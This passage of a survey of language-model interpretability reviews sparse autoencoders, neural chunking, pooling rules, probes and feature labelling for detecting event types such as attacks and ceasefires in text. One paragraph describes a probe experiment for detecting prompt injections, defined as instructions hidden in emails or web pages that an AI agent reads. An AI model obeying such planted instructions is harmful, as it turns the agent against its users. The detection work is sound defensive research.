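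Luo and colleagues also retrained Temporal SAEs. On Gemma, the high-level features were smoother than the low-level ones, as Bhalla and colleagues had found. On Pythia, the order was reversed. The smoothness score measures how sharply a feature's activation changes between tokens, so lower is smoother. Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, whereas the retrained version had 0.18 and 0.11. Luo and colleagues gave the two reconstruction terms different weights, which may explain the reversal. These results show that a feature in the high-level group does not necessarily last over many tokens.

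Their final experiment, on prompt injection, comes closer to detecting something that happened earlier in a text. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction for an AI agent in an email or web page that the agent will read. Luo and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the end of the untrusted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. They included only failed attacks, so the probe could not rely on the agent's later misbehaviour. The fast features identified injections best at the start, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features retained a clearer signal. A slow feature for armed attack could similarly show that a report had mentioned shelling several sentences earlier, but it would then be poor at locating the mention.

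### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average a model's activations over each turn (one message in a conversation), then train an otherwise standard SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out grammar and word choice, which vary from token to token, and keeps properties that many tokens share.

They trained the SAE on about 1.58 million turns from chatbot conversations, using activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It had 32,768 features, with about 128 active per turn. Its reconstruction error on averaged activations was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an SAE trained on single tokens. On single tokens, the first SAE's error was 1.799, which is worse than the error of 1 from a reconstruction of all zeros, so its features cannot be used to locate anything within a turn.

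For the main evaluation, a language model wrote a 24-part summary of each turn, covering content, form, voice, function and other properties. A judge model then compared lists of feature labels from two SAEs and chose the list that described the turn more completely. In a separate test, the judge had to pick which of ten turns a list of labels described. For the per-token SAE, Der and colleagues ranked features by either their strongest or their total response in the turn.

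| Features | Comparisons won on completeness | Correct matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Per-token, strongest response | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Per-token, total response | 60.2% | 87.0% |

Turn-averaged features describe a message's general character better than per-token features, which capture the details that make it distinctive. In one example, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features for this reply included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the per-token features covered only digits and arithmetic.

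Averaging is likely to weaken the signal from a brief event. If a 300-token message mentions an attack in one clause, and an attack feature would have a strength of 10 on 15 of those tokens and 0 on the others, the average is 0.5. The average also does not record order. "Talks followed the shelling" and "shelling followed the talks" would differ only to the extent that the model's activations on individual words already reflect which came first. The method works on a span of any length, and shorter spans would reduce both problems, but someone would then have to decide where each event begins and ends.

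### Neural chunking

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for recurring patterns of activity, which they call chunks, without using an SAE. A chunk consists of a set of neurons and their typical values. An activation belongs to the chunk if its values for those neurons lie within a set distance of the typical ones.

They use three ways of finding chunks. In very small networks, they convert each neuron's activity into a few discrete levels, write the network's state as a string of digits, and repeatedly merge strings that often occur next to each other. This produces chunks that extend over several steps of a sequence. In large models without labels, they learn a dictionary of vectors so that each activation closely matches one of them. In large models with labels, they use population averaging:

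1. They average the activations at every place where a labelled concept occurs.
2. They keep only the neurons that stay close to their average at all of those places.
3. They set the distance limit from the largest deviation in the training text.
4. They repeat this with 40 different tolerances and choose the one that best separates the concept from other text.

Most of the tests in language models concern single words, such as "cheese", but one concerns a sequence of events. Wu and colleagues wrote stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They applied population averaging to Llama 3 8B at the end of each sentence in 20 of these stories and 13 control stories with a different structure. They then tested the resulting chunks on 18 new stories that followed the pattern and 15 that did not. The chunks were active at sentence ends only in the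 stories that followed the pattern.

Reading activations at the end of a sentence works well for events because the model has processed the whole description by then. Wu and colleagues conclude that the chunks capture an abstract narrative structure, but with so few stories, a simpler explanation is hard to rule out. A chunk that represented only buying and eating food, regardless of order, would produce the same result unless the control stories contained the same activities in a different order. Testing for a pattern such as shelling, talks and truce would require similar controls, for example stories in which a truce breaks down and shelling begins.

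To test whether chunks affect a model's behaviour, Wu and colleagues grafted them into unrelated prompts. They set a chunk's neurons to their typical values at one position and let the model continue writing. Grafting the chunk for "cheese" or "cake" steered the text towards that food, and setting the same neurons to zero could make the model avoid the word. In a tiny network trained on sequences of letters, grafting a state from elsewhere in the sequence changed the next predicted letter as expected. Wu and colleagues did not graft the narrative chunks, so it is unknown whether Llama uses them when it continues a story.

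### When shelling gives way to talks

Passage A is difficult for any method that favours lasting features, because the topic of war and diplomacy continues through the whole sentence while the event changes from shelling to talks. The reward for smoothness may therefore favour the topic over the events.

The contrastive term in Temporal SAEs shows how this can happen. Suppose a topic feature and an attack feature are both active at strength 1 on "sides", and on the next word, "met", a negotiation feature replaces the attack feature. The cosine similarity between the two words is 0.5, but it would be 1 if the high-level group contained only the topic feature. If the batch contains one other text, with a similarity of 0, the contrastive term is 0.47 with the event features and 0.31 without them. Moving the event features to the low-level group therefore lowers the loss, but it would mix them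 with features for commas and parts of speech.

The pressure may be weak, since only one of the 16 pairs of neighbouring words in passage A spans the change. It would be stronger in the version that compares each word with a random earlier one, because about 37 percent of those pairs would span the change. Event features can also lower the loss by distinguishing one war report from another, but the training batches mix web pages, books, papers and code, so the topic alone is usually enough to tell two texts apart.

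Persistent SAEs have no explicit reward for smoothness, and training could give an attack feature a moderate *λ*. But each feature has one *λ* for all texts, whether an attack takes up three words or three pages. A slow state also lags behind the text. For example, an attack feature and a negotiation feature could both have a *λ* of 0.824, like the conflict feature on Gemma. If the attack feature has been fully active up to "sides" and the negotiation feature becomes fully active at "met", the negotiation state does not overtake the attack state until the fourth word, "and", after the text has already said that the envoys met in Geneva.

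Most published results on change concern switches between unrelated subjects. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences, one each on biology, physics, business ethics and politics, and compared feature similarity within and between sentences. The gap was 0.57 for the slow states of the Persistent SAE and 0.14 for the high-level features of the Temporal SAE. This was a single example, and averaging over time by itself makes nearby tokens more alike. Without the averaging, the gap for the same slow features was only 0.03. The result shows that a slow state can change with the topic, but detecting a new event within the same topic is much harder.

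*Priors in Time* includes the most relevant test. The paper's method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention mechanism to predict as much of each activation as possible from earlier tokens, and describes the remainder with a few sparse features. The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, then compared the features on pairs of tokens from the same event and from different events. The predictable part was much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary SAE features had low similarity in general. A slowly changing signal can therefore follow the events in a story, even though the characters and setting presumably stay the same from one event to the next.

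That test shows where one event ends and another begins, but not what type of event each one is. The result would be the same even if an attack in one story had nothing in common with an attack in another. To find event types, researchers would have to compare events across stories and check that two attacks resemble each other more than an attack resembles the talks that follow it. Bhalla and colleagues tried only one division, into high-level and low-level features, and they suggest adding levels for books, paragraphs and sentences. Many events would fit best at the sentence level, between the topic and the word.

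Slow features also make passage C harder to interpret, because a conflict feature could stay active on "By dawn the bridge was gone" only as a carryover from the preceding sentences. To test whether the feature reflects an inference about the bridge, a researcher would have to place that sentence after a report of shelling and after a report of heavy rain, then add a sentence to the shelling version that blames the river.

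## From single tokens to a verdict on a whole passage

A feature gives one number per token, but "this passage reports an armed attack" is a claim about the whole passage. Researchers therefore use a pooling rule to reduce the numbers to a single score, and count the event as present if the score exceeds a threshold. The choice of pooling rule can reverse the result. Researchers also train classifiers on labelled passages or combine many features into one category. Most tests of these methods concern topics, emotions or harmful text, so their relevance to event types is largely inferred.

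### Mean, maximum, last token or count

Suppose an armed-attack feature responds to two passages of 12 tokens each. In the first, its strength is 9 on one token in the middle and 0 on the rest. In the second, its strength is 0.8 on every token.

| Pooling rule | One response of 9 | Steady 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 9 | 0.8 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.8 |
| Number of tokens above 5 | 1 | 0 |
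| Number of tokens above 0.5 | 1 | 12 |

The first passage has the higher maximum, and the second has the higher mean. A trigger such as "shelling" could produce the first passage's higher maximum. The second passage's higher mean could come from a theme of war that runs through the text, or from a slight overlap with another feature's direction. The maximum is therefore better suited to brief event mentions, and the mean to topics.

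Both rules are sensitive to length. In a longer text, a brief event contributes less to the mean, as with turn-averaged SAEs, and the maximum is more likely to produce a false alarm. If each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, the maximum rule has a 1.2 percent chance of misclassifying a 12-token passage without an attack, and a 63 percent chance for a 1,000-token article without one.

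The last token's activation can draw on the whole passage, but it may emphasise what the text mentioned last. Passage A ends with "truce", so this activation might show negotiation clearly and the shelling only faintly.

### Why the strongest responses work best

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) compared several of these rules. Each token was scored by its dot product with the direction for a labelled concept. For each rule, the layer and threshold were those with the best F1 score on a validation set. The text datasets included PERSUADE, which contains argumentative essays, and an extended version of GoEmotions, which contains Reddit comments labelled with emotions. The table gives test results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which reads both text and images.

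| Method | PERSUADE | El Capitan (text) | GoEmotions | COCO (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Summary token | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Asking the model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Maximum | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The maximum beat the best alternative by 9 to 12 points on text and by 14 points on COCO. The last token did about as badly as a random one, although a probe trained specifically on last tokens might do much better.

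Using the highest token score could have worked best even if most tokens carried a clear signal, so Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold to check. Detection of most concepts was best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of tokens labelled with the concept exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold captured more of those tokens but also let in too many from texts without the concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40 percent of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the level that 2 percent of unrelated tokens reached. Goldberg and colleagues call the reliable, highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators.

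The proposed explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Suppose a head looks for a concept and also writes that concept back into the activations. In simplified form, it changes the concept's strength *s* on token *i* to

*s*ᵢ + *λ*(*w*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*s*ₙ)

where *λ* is the strength of the head's output. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*γs*ᵢ*s*ⱼ), with *γ* setting how sharply the head focuses. A token on which the concept is already strong therefore attends more to other such tokens and gains more from them. Take 12 tokens with strengths of 2, 1 and ten zeros, and let *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5. One step raises the strengths to 2.87, 1.49 and 0.25. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.38, while the gap between the second and the rest grows only to 1.24.

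After enough steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the strong tokens fade. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to reach that stage. They found heads of this kind for every concept and model they studied. Disabling those heads narrowed the gap between the strongest tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory does not explain why some tokens start out stronger than others.

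The results apply only partly to the published features for ceasefires and war. With SAE features, the maximum was still competitive, but changing how much of the upper range counted made little difference, perhaps because SAE training already removes weak responses. None of the datasets in the table tests event types.

Taking the maximum can also produce false positives for events. One strong response to "battle" would be enough to classify passage B, which is about cancer, as a report of fighting. Averaging over the sentence might dilute that error, but it would also dilute the response to a genuine mention of shelling, so pooling cannot correct a feature that responds to the wrong thing.

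### Training a probe on labelled reports

If researchers already know which event type they want, they can collect passages with and without it and train a probe. The simplest common choice is logistic regression. It takes an activation *h*, often from the last token, and estimates the probability that the passage reports the event:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w·h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *b* to fit the labels. ACLED's descriptions would suit this method because each has one label for the whole incident. If the positive examples are attacks and the negative ones are football reports, a probe that detects only the topic of war can score perfectly. Using reports of peace talks from the same war and sentences like passage B as negative examples would make the task harder and the result more informative.

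Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more flexible probe called a recursive feature machine. It learns which differences between activations matter for the label:

1. It predicts the label of a new activation from the labelled ones, giving more influence to those nearby. At first, every dimension counts equally towards distance.
2. At each training example, it measures how the prediction would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. This gives a list of slopes, the gradient *g*.
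3. It averages the matrices *gg*ᵀ over all examples into one matrix, *M*. Directions that strongly affect the prediction get large values in *M*.
4. It measures squared distance as (*x* − *z*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *z*) from then on, and repeats the process.

The concept's directions are the top eigenvectors of the final *M*, those with the largest eigenvalues. Labels can solve the problem that grammar caused for clustering. In the earlier example, "attacked" was at a squared distance of 4 from "negotiated" and 9 from "bombardment", so the two verbs merged first. If *M* gives event type a weight of 2 and part of speech a weight of 0.1, the squared distances become 8 and 0.9, and "attacked" is now closer to "bombardment".

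Beaglehole and colleagues train one such probe per layer on last-token activations. They then measure each passage along the directions from all layers and train a final classifier on those measurements. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They tested it on hallucinations (false statements by a model), toxicity, harmful requests and truthfulness, but not on event types.

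The benefit of the more complex probe varied. On answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, recursive feature machines reached an F1 of 0.939 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.934 for logistic regression that also combined layers. The gap widened to 0.720 against 0.638 when the directions learned on HaluEval were applied to a more general test, but linear regression that combined layers scored 0.711 on that test. Someone building a detector for armed attacks could reasonably start with a linear probe and try the more complex one only if the linear probe fails.

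### Probes against SAE features

An SAE might help a probe learn from fewer examples. If one feature already responds to armed attacks, a classifier needs only a few examples to find it, whereas a probe on raw activations has to learn a direction across thousands of dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, which include deciding whether a headline made the front page and whether a tweet is happy.

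For each task, they passed the last token's activation from Gemma 2 9B through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on those features. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. They scored every method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

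The comparison imitates a researcher who can try everything but cannot see the test answers. This researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the choices led to their selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
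- They made one class rare, down to 5 percent of examples.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test texts, for instance by translating them.

SAE probes gave no advantage on average under the first three conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression on the changed texts. The result for scarce data is especially relevant to events, because labelled examples of rare types, such as coups, are hard to collect. An SAE probe might still do better for a particular event type, as it did on some individual tasks.

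Extra features can make a probe worse, as happened in a translated task that involved detecting the phrase "living room". The probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the translated texts by 0.024. A probe for attacks could similarly include a feature for something like Middle Eastern place names and then fail on reports from Myanmar.

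Kantamneni and colleagues also tried probes that use several tokens. SAEs looked promising at first, but ordinary probes gave the same results after simple improvements.

Peng and colleagues accept these findings and offer an explanation. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose some of the activation's information because reconstruction is imperfect. This argument alone is not conclusive, because features that hold less information but arrange it more conveniently could still help when labels are scarce. The experiment with scarce data makes the case persuasive. They also cite a second evaluation, with 500 concepts, in which four other methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model.

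They instead recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. For example, one SAE trained on political speeches learned a feature that represents criticism of Congress for inaction, though no one had specified that concept in advance. An SAE might suggest that a model distinguishes threats of attack from actual attacks, and researchers could then label examples of both and train a probe to check.

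### What news categories show

AG News, a common test set in this field, sorts news articles by topic rather than by event. Its four categories are World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. "World" covers a border clash, the truce that ends it and the election that follows, all under one label.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how differently a neuron or SAE feature responds to the four categories of AG News. The score is 0 if its responses have the same distribution for every category and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The average score was 0.366 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000.

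SAE features seem to separate the categories better, but the scoring may exaggerate the difference. Any unit that responds to only one category gets a score of 1, so a feature that is active on a single article in the dataset gets that score whatever it represents. Such rare features are far more common in SAEs than among ordinary neurons.

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) look for finer concepts within the categories. They start with language models adapted to a classification task such as AG News and train an SAE on one token per text. In models that generate text, this is the token just before the label, whose representation contains the information the model needs to predict the label. They train a small classifier alongside the SAE to reproduce the model's label from a subset of the features, which concentrates the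 relevant concepts in that subset. A further penalty discourages any feature from being active on more than about 10 percent of the texts.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the method found concepts such as "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam" within AG News. These are narrower than the dataset's four categories but still read as topics. Le Bail and colleagues measured coherence by comparing the texts that activate the same concept with a separate sentence-similarity model. On GPT-J, the method's standardised score averaged 0.47 over four datasets, against 0.15 for an ordinary SAE. Removing a concept changed the label on 12 percent of the texts where it was active, compared with 9 percent for the ordinary SAE.

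This measure of coherence could be misleading for event types. A sentence reporting an air strike in Gaza may well be more similar to one reporting talks in Gaza than to one reporting an air strike in Sudan. A feature for Gaza could then score higher than a feature for air strikes.

### Combining features into topics

An event type may not have a single feature that covers all of it. If an SAE has separate features for air strikes, artillery and ambushes, the simplest solution is to count an armed attack as present when any of them responds strongly. This recovers cases that a broader "armed attack" feature misses because of feature absorption. But false alarms add up, and ten features that each respond wrongly to 1 percent of passages could together misclassify as many as 10 percent.

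In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) learn the combinations from a collection of documents. Their mechanistic topic models find SAE features that tend to occur in the same documents, as traditional topic models do with words.

The method first turns each document into a list of counts, one for each feature. A feature's count is the number of tokens on which its strength exceeds the 80th percentile of its responses in the SAE's training data. Because each feature has its own threshold, a feature that is always weak is not at a disadvantage. But a feature that responds to one trigger gets a count of 1, while a feature for the general subject may get 50.

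In the simplest version, each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a set of weights over features. If *θ*ₖ is the share of topic *k* in a document and *β*ₖᵢ is the weight of feature *i* in that topic, the expected share of feature *i* in the document's counts is

*θ*₁*β*₁ᵢ + *θ*₂*β*₂ᵢ + … + *θ*ₖ*β*ₖᵢ

Suppose a longer version of passage A is 60 percent "fighting" and 40 percent "talks", and a ceasefire feature has a weight of 0.01 in the first topic and 0.05 in the second. About 2.6 percent of the document's counts should then come from that feature. Training finds the topics and mixtures that best explain the counts.

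Zheng and colleagues used about 16,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, with labels from Neuronpedia. They discarded features for grammar, formatting and programming, as well as any feature active on more than 1 percent of the SAE's training data, which left about 8,750. The 1 percent limit would remove the GPT-2 feature for war reporting, which is active on 2 percent of tokens, but keep the ceasefire features.

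One published topic comes from documents about the Armenian genocide. Its feature labels mention wartime atrocities, including the Holocaust, as well as combat and protests. Together, these labels describe the documents fairly well. But ACLED classifies protests and combat as different event types, so the combination is a historical theme rather than a category of event.

The same topic shows a problem with relying on labels. A language model checks each topic for features that do not seem to belong, and here it removed two, one labelled as Azerbaijani music and instruments and the other as archaeological discoveries and remains. Zheng and colleagues think both labels are probably wrong. The features may have been relevant, since Azerbaijan borders Armenia and reports of mass killing often mention human remains. If so, the check removed relevant features from the description because their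 labels were wrong.

GPT-4.1 compared the topics that two methods had assigned to the same document and chose the set that described it better. The comparisons covered eight datasets and presented topics either as lists or as one-sentence summaries. A mechanistic model ranked first in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and format. The largest gains were on poems, stories and short emotional comments. On AG News, the simplest mechanistic model would be expected to beat its word-based counterpart 53 percent of the time with lists and 64 percent with summaries.

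The word-based methods did better on news by a second measure. GPT-4.1 rated how closely the items in each topic were related, on a scale from 1 to 3. The best word-based method scored 2.92 on AG News, and the best mechanistic one scored 2.74.

GPT-4.1's judgements appear to be a reasonable substitute for human ones. Zheng and colleagues had 68 people rank topics for Wikipedia articles and poems, and the resulting rankings of methods correlated with the model's at 0.76 to 0.95. But both the people and the model were asked how well the topics captured a document's general meaning, and a topic that mixed attacks with ceasefires could do very well on that question.

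### Grouping features from a diplomacy game

The closest work to studying negotiation as an event type uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control European powers, exchange messages, form alliances and often break them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model to play it and studied how its behaviour changed during training.

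They used an SAE with about 262,000 features to analyse the activations of a second model, Gemma 3 27B, as it read transcripts of 900 games. They did not examine Qwen's activations, so any negotiation feature they found is a feature of Gemma reading about negotiation and does not show what Qwen represents when it negotiates.

Each transcript is about 50,000 tokens long, so pooling was essential. For each feature and game, Yan and colleagues scored the agent's own text in four ways, recording whether the feature was ever active and the maximum, mean and sum of its activations. They measured how each score changed as training progressed. Using the sum with a standard rank correlation produced the highest share of useful groups, but the four scores tended to pick out different features, so they kept the results of all four.

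A language model then labelled the selected features, rated how interesting each one was, and grouped the interesting ones into themes. The example theme in its instructions was "Alliance-Building Language", which combined features for words like "our" with features for phrases like "work together" and "I propose". The resulting themes included building coalitions against a common enemy, proposing formal non-aggression pacts and issuing ultimatums. These are close to the CAMEO codes for what governments say to one another, and closer to event types than most of the published features for war and peace are.

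Yan and colleagues checked the groups in three main ways. First, three developers of the game environment rated whether each description was clear and helpful, without knowing which method had produced it. Themes scored 0.83 out of 1 for clarity and 0.85 for helpfulness, compared with 0.72 and 0.63 for single features.

Second, language models guessed which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description as a hint. The hint significantly improved the guesses for 26 of 29 themes (90 percent) and for 9 of 20 single features (45 percent). Descriptions that a language model wrote from summaries of the games helped in 3 of 14 cases (21 percent).

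Third, 32 volunteers did a similar task, with mixed results. The description of coalition building raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points, while the one for non-aggression pacts lowered it by 15. The 277 responses were spread over 18 descriptions, so the figure for any one theme is very uncertain. Still, a description that looks clear to experts does not necessarily help people classify new text.

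The second and third checks measure whether a theme becomes more or less common during training, not whether it identifies negotiation. A theme that picked out every proposal for an alliance would fail both checks if the agents proposed alliances equally often throughout training. A theme that picked out only pompous language would pass if the agents became more pompous, even if half the messages it selected contained no proposal.

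## Naming a concept from the text that activates it

After training, an SAE feature is a numbered direction without a name. Usually a language model names it after reading passages that strongly activate it, which is how the published features for ceasefires and peace talks got their labels. The name depends heavily on which passages the model reads. Newer methods describe a feature or an activation directly in words, without example passages, but these descriptions can be wrong even when they are fluent.

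### From passages to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly the feature responds to each token.
2. Keep the passages with the strongest responses, cut each to a short snippet, and mark the tokens that respond.
3. Add the words that the feature promotes, and sometimes those it suppresses.
4. Ask a person or a language model for a short description that fits all of this.

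Researchers adopted the automated version after a 2023 project in which GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf note that such descriptions are often too broad and change with the prompt and the model that writes them.

Some labelling prompts also include text that activates the feature more weakly. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, reproduces several labels produced from such prompts for a very small model. One feature responds most strongly to forms of "grow" and more weakly to related words such as "rise" and "expand", so a single name covers most of the range. Another responds most strongly to words like "wanted" and "my", less to "roughly" and "halfway", and weakly to almost anything. The labelling model described it as combining first-person pronouns, actions and the passage of time. A human labeller, apparently going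 by the words the feature promotes, wrote that it predicts "me", "myself" or "I".

A label can also leave out what a feature's examples have in common. The language model's label for a third feature was that it responds to physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Grindrod looked at the strongest examples, which included "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and concluded that the feature responds to verbs applied to parts of the body.

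### Nuclear weapons or international conflict?

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) show how the name given to a feature can change with the strength of its response. They studied a BERT model trained to sort AG News articles into the dataset's four categories. Their SAE has 6,144 features, with eight active on each token.

For one feature, five of the six strongest examples concern nuclear weapons. The six examples with activation strengths between 1.58 and 2.02 come from articles about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported by Israeli media, a threat from Pakistan and similar subjects. Kerrigan and colleagues describe these weaker activations as related to international conflict more broadly.

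Other names fit the examples too. The marked token in all six strongest examples is "bombs", "weapon" or "weapons", and the one example that does not mention nuclear weapons is from a business article about people using something "as weapons". The feature might therefore track words related to weapons. The weaker examples include a plan for autonomous states and a prime minister's return to politics, neither of which is clearly a conflict. All six belong to the World category, which the model was trained to recognise, so the weaker responses might only reflect world news.

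Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, shows the strongest examples by default and lets the user choose another activation range, rather than sampling across the full range by a fixed rule. It also sorts all the articles that activate a feature into bins by their highest activation, and charts the classifier's average probability for each news category in each bin. This chart covers the full range, but it cannot separate articles about nuclear weapons from those about other conflicts, because both fall under the World category.

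The better name depends on how someone will use it. Suppose the feature responds to 1,000 passages. The 50 that activate it most strongly concern nuclear disputes between countries, 400 others concern other international conflicts, and the remaining 550 concern neither. As a name for every response, "nuclear weapons" has a precision of 5 percent and "international conflict" 45 percent. Both names are correct for all of the strongest 50, but "nuclear weapons" is more informative. A name should come with the range of activation strengths it describes.

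A feature's weaker responses are not always related to its stronger ones. Another feature in the same SAE responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttled" in a sentence about neglect and to "Enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. Superposition could produce these stray responses, or the feature could be partly tracking the words themselves.

Recent work on neurons is more encouraging. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. If this is right, single neurons are much better candidates for concepts than researchers had thought, and many weak responses are extensions of a central concept. Mowshowitz considers the work important but somewhat overstated.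 The estimate also does not show how many neurons track event types, because a neuron's main job could be to respond to a word or a topic.

Snippets can also omit context needed to name a feature. Someone who saw only "attack, Israeli media said" would not know whether the next sentence reported the attack or denied it. In a pilot study of SAEfarer, five doctoral students often asked to see the whole article, because a few words around the marked token did not always explain why the feature activated. Activations could change when a snippet was copied into the tool, because the model no longer had the rest of the article.

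### A label drawn only from news

A feature's strongest examples depend on what the corpus contains. If AG News had no articles about nuclear weapons, the passages about troops and military operations could have topped the list, and the same feature would have been named "international conflict" from the start.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept when they searched one corpus for the sentences that activated it most strongly, and a different concept when they searched another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each corpus containing only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

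Current labels are based on text from a wide range of corpora. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists general web text, chatbot conversations, physics papers, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, among others. Two features with the same label may therefore have been labelled from very different kinds of text.

Event labels are especially exposed to this, because the obvious place to look for events is the news. Suppose a feature simply tracks the word "strike". These invented examples show how its name could depend on the corpus:

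| Corpus | A strong example | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| War reports | The strike hit a fuel depot near the port. | Air strikes |
| Business news | The strike closed every depot for a week. | Industrial action |
| Baseball reports | He swung late and took the third strike. | Baseball |
| All three | A mixture of the above | The word "strike" |

Only the mixed corpus leads to the right name. A label can also be too narrow. In a collection of war reports, a feature that covers any organised use of force, from medieval sieges to police raids, would look like "modern warfare", and nothing in those reports would contradict that label. Adding fiction, history, sport and medicine to the corpus would help with both problems. Medical text, for example, would include sentences like passage B, in which a woman wins her battle with cancer.

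### Coffee and coffins

A broad corpus does not guarantee an accurate label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined published SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled from a large collection of web text.

One feature in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop" and seems to track the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Web text presumably mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so the passages that activate the feature most strongly could nearly all be about coffee even if the feature has nothing to do with drinks. Similarly, a feature labelled as concerning Morocco responds to "morsel" and "morals".

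Event words carry the same risk. If a model splits "shelling" into "shell" and "ing", a feature for the token "shell" would activate on war reports and on recipes that involve shelling peas. If most of its examples came from war reports, it could easily be labeled "artillery attacks".

Other labels were wrong about context. Ronge and colleagues tested three features on short phrases:

- A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to "coffee" alone. It responded to whatever followed phrases like "cup of" or "drank", including "cup of poison".
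- A feature for topics related to coffee responded to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".
- A feature for mentions of coffee responded to the word whatever surrounded it, even in a string of nonsense.

The second pattern is the most promising for an event feature, because the feature would respond to "Geneva" as part of a negotiation only when the text reports one. The first is the most misleading. A feature that responded to whatever follows "agreed to a" would activate on "truce" in passage A and would look like a feature for peace agreements in news examples. Testing it on "The shop agreed to a refund" would reveal the mistake. None of the three labels indicates how much the feature depends on context.

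Labels may also imply differences between features that don't exist. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee in slightly different ways, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to them, rescaling the responses to make them comparable. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms. The same could be true of features labelled "peace talks", "diplomatic negotiations" and "political agreements".

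Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show what can go wrong, so the study does not measure how common such errors are. They also found features that matched their labels well. One feature responds to mentions of coffee in German and Japanese as well as English, and a more abstract feature for regret and mourning responds to "grief", "sorrow" and "aching". An event feature could match its label equally well, but the label alone would not show this.

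### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

Even an accurate label leaves open the philosophical question of whether a model builds meanings out of features. SAEs rebuild activations by adding features together, but the model may not build meanings that way. If it does, "king" might consist of features for masculine, royal and leader, and "truce" of features for war, agreement and stopping.

Grindrod argues that successful reconstruction does not support the view that features are parts of an activation's meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and recombining them will reproduce many words. The columns are parts of the printed words, but we can't learn from them what the words mean.

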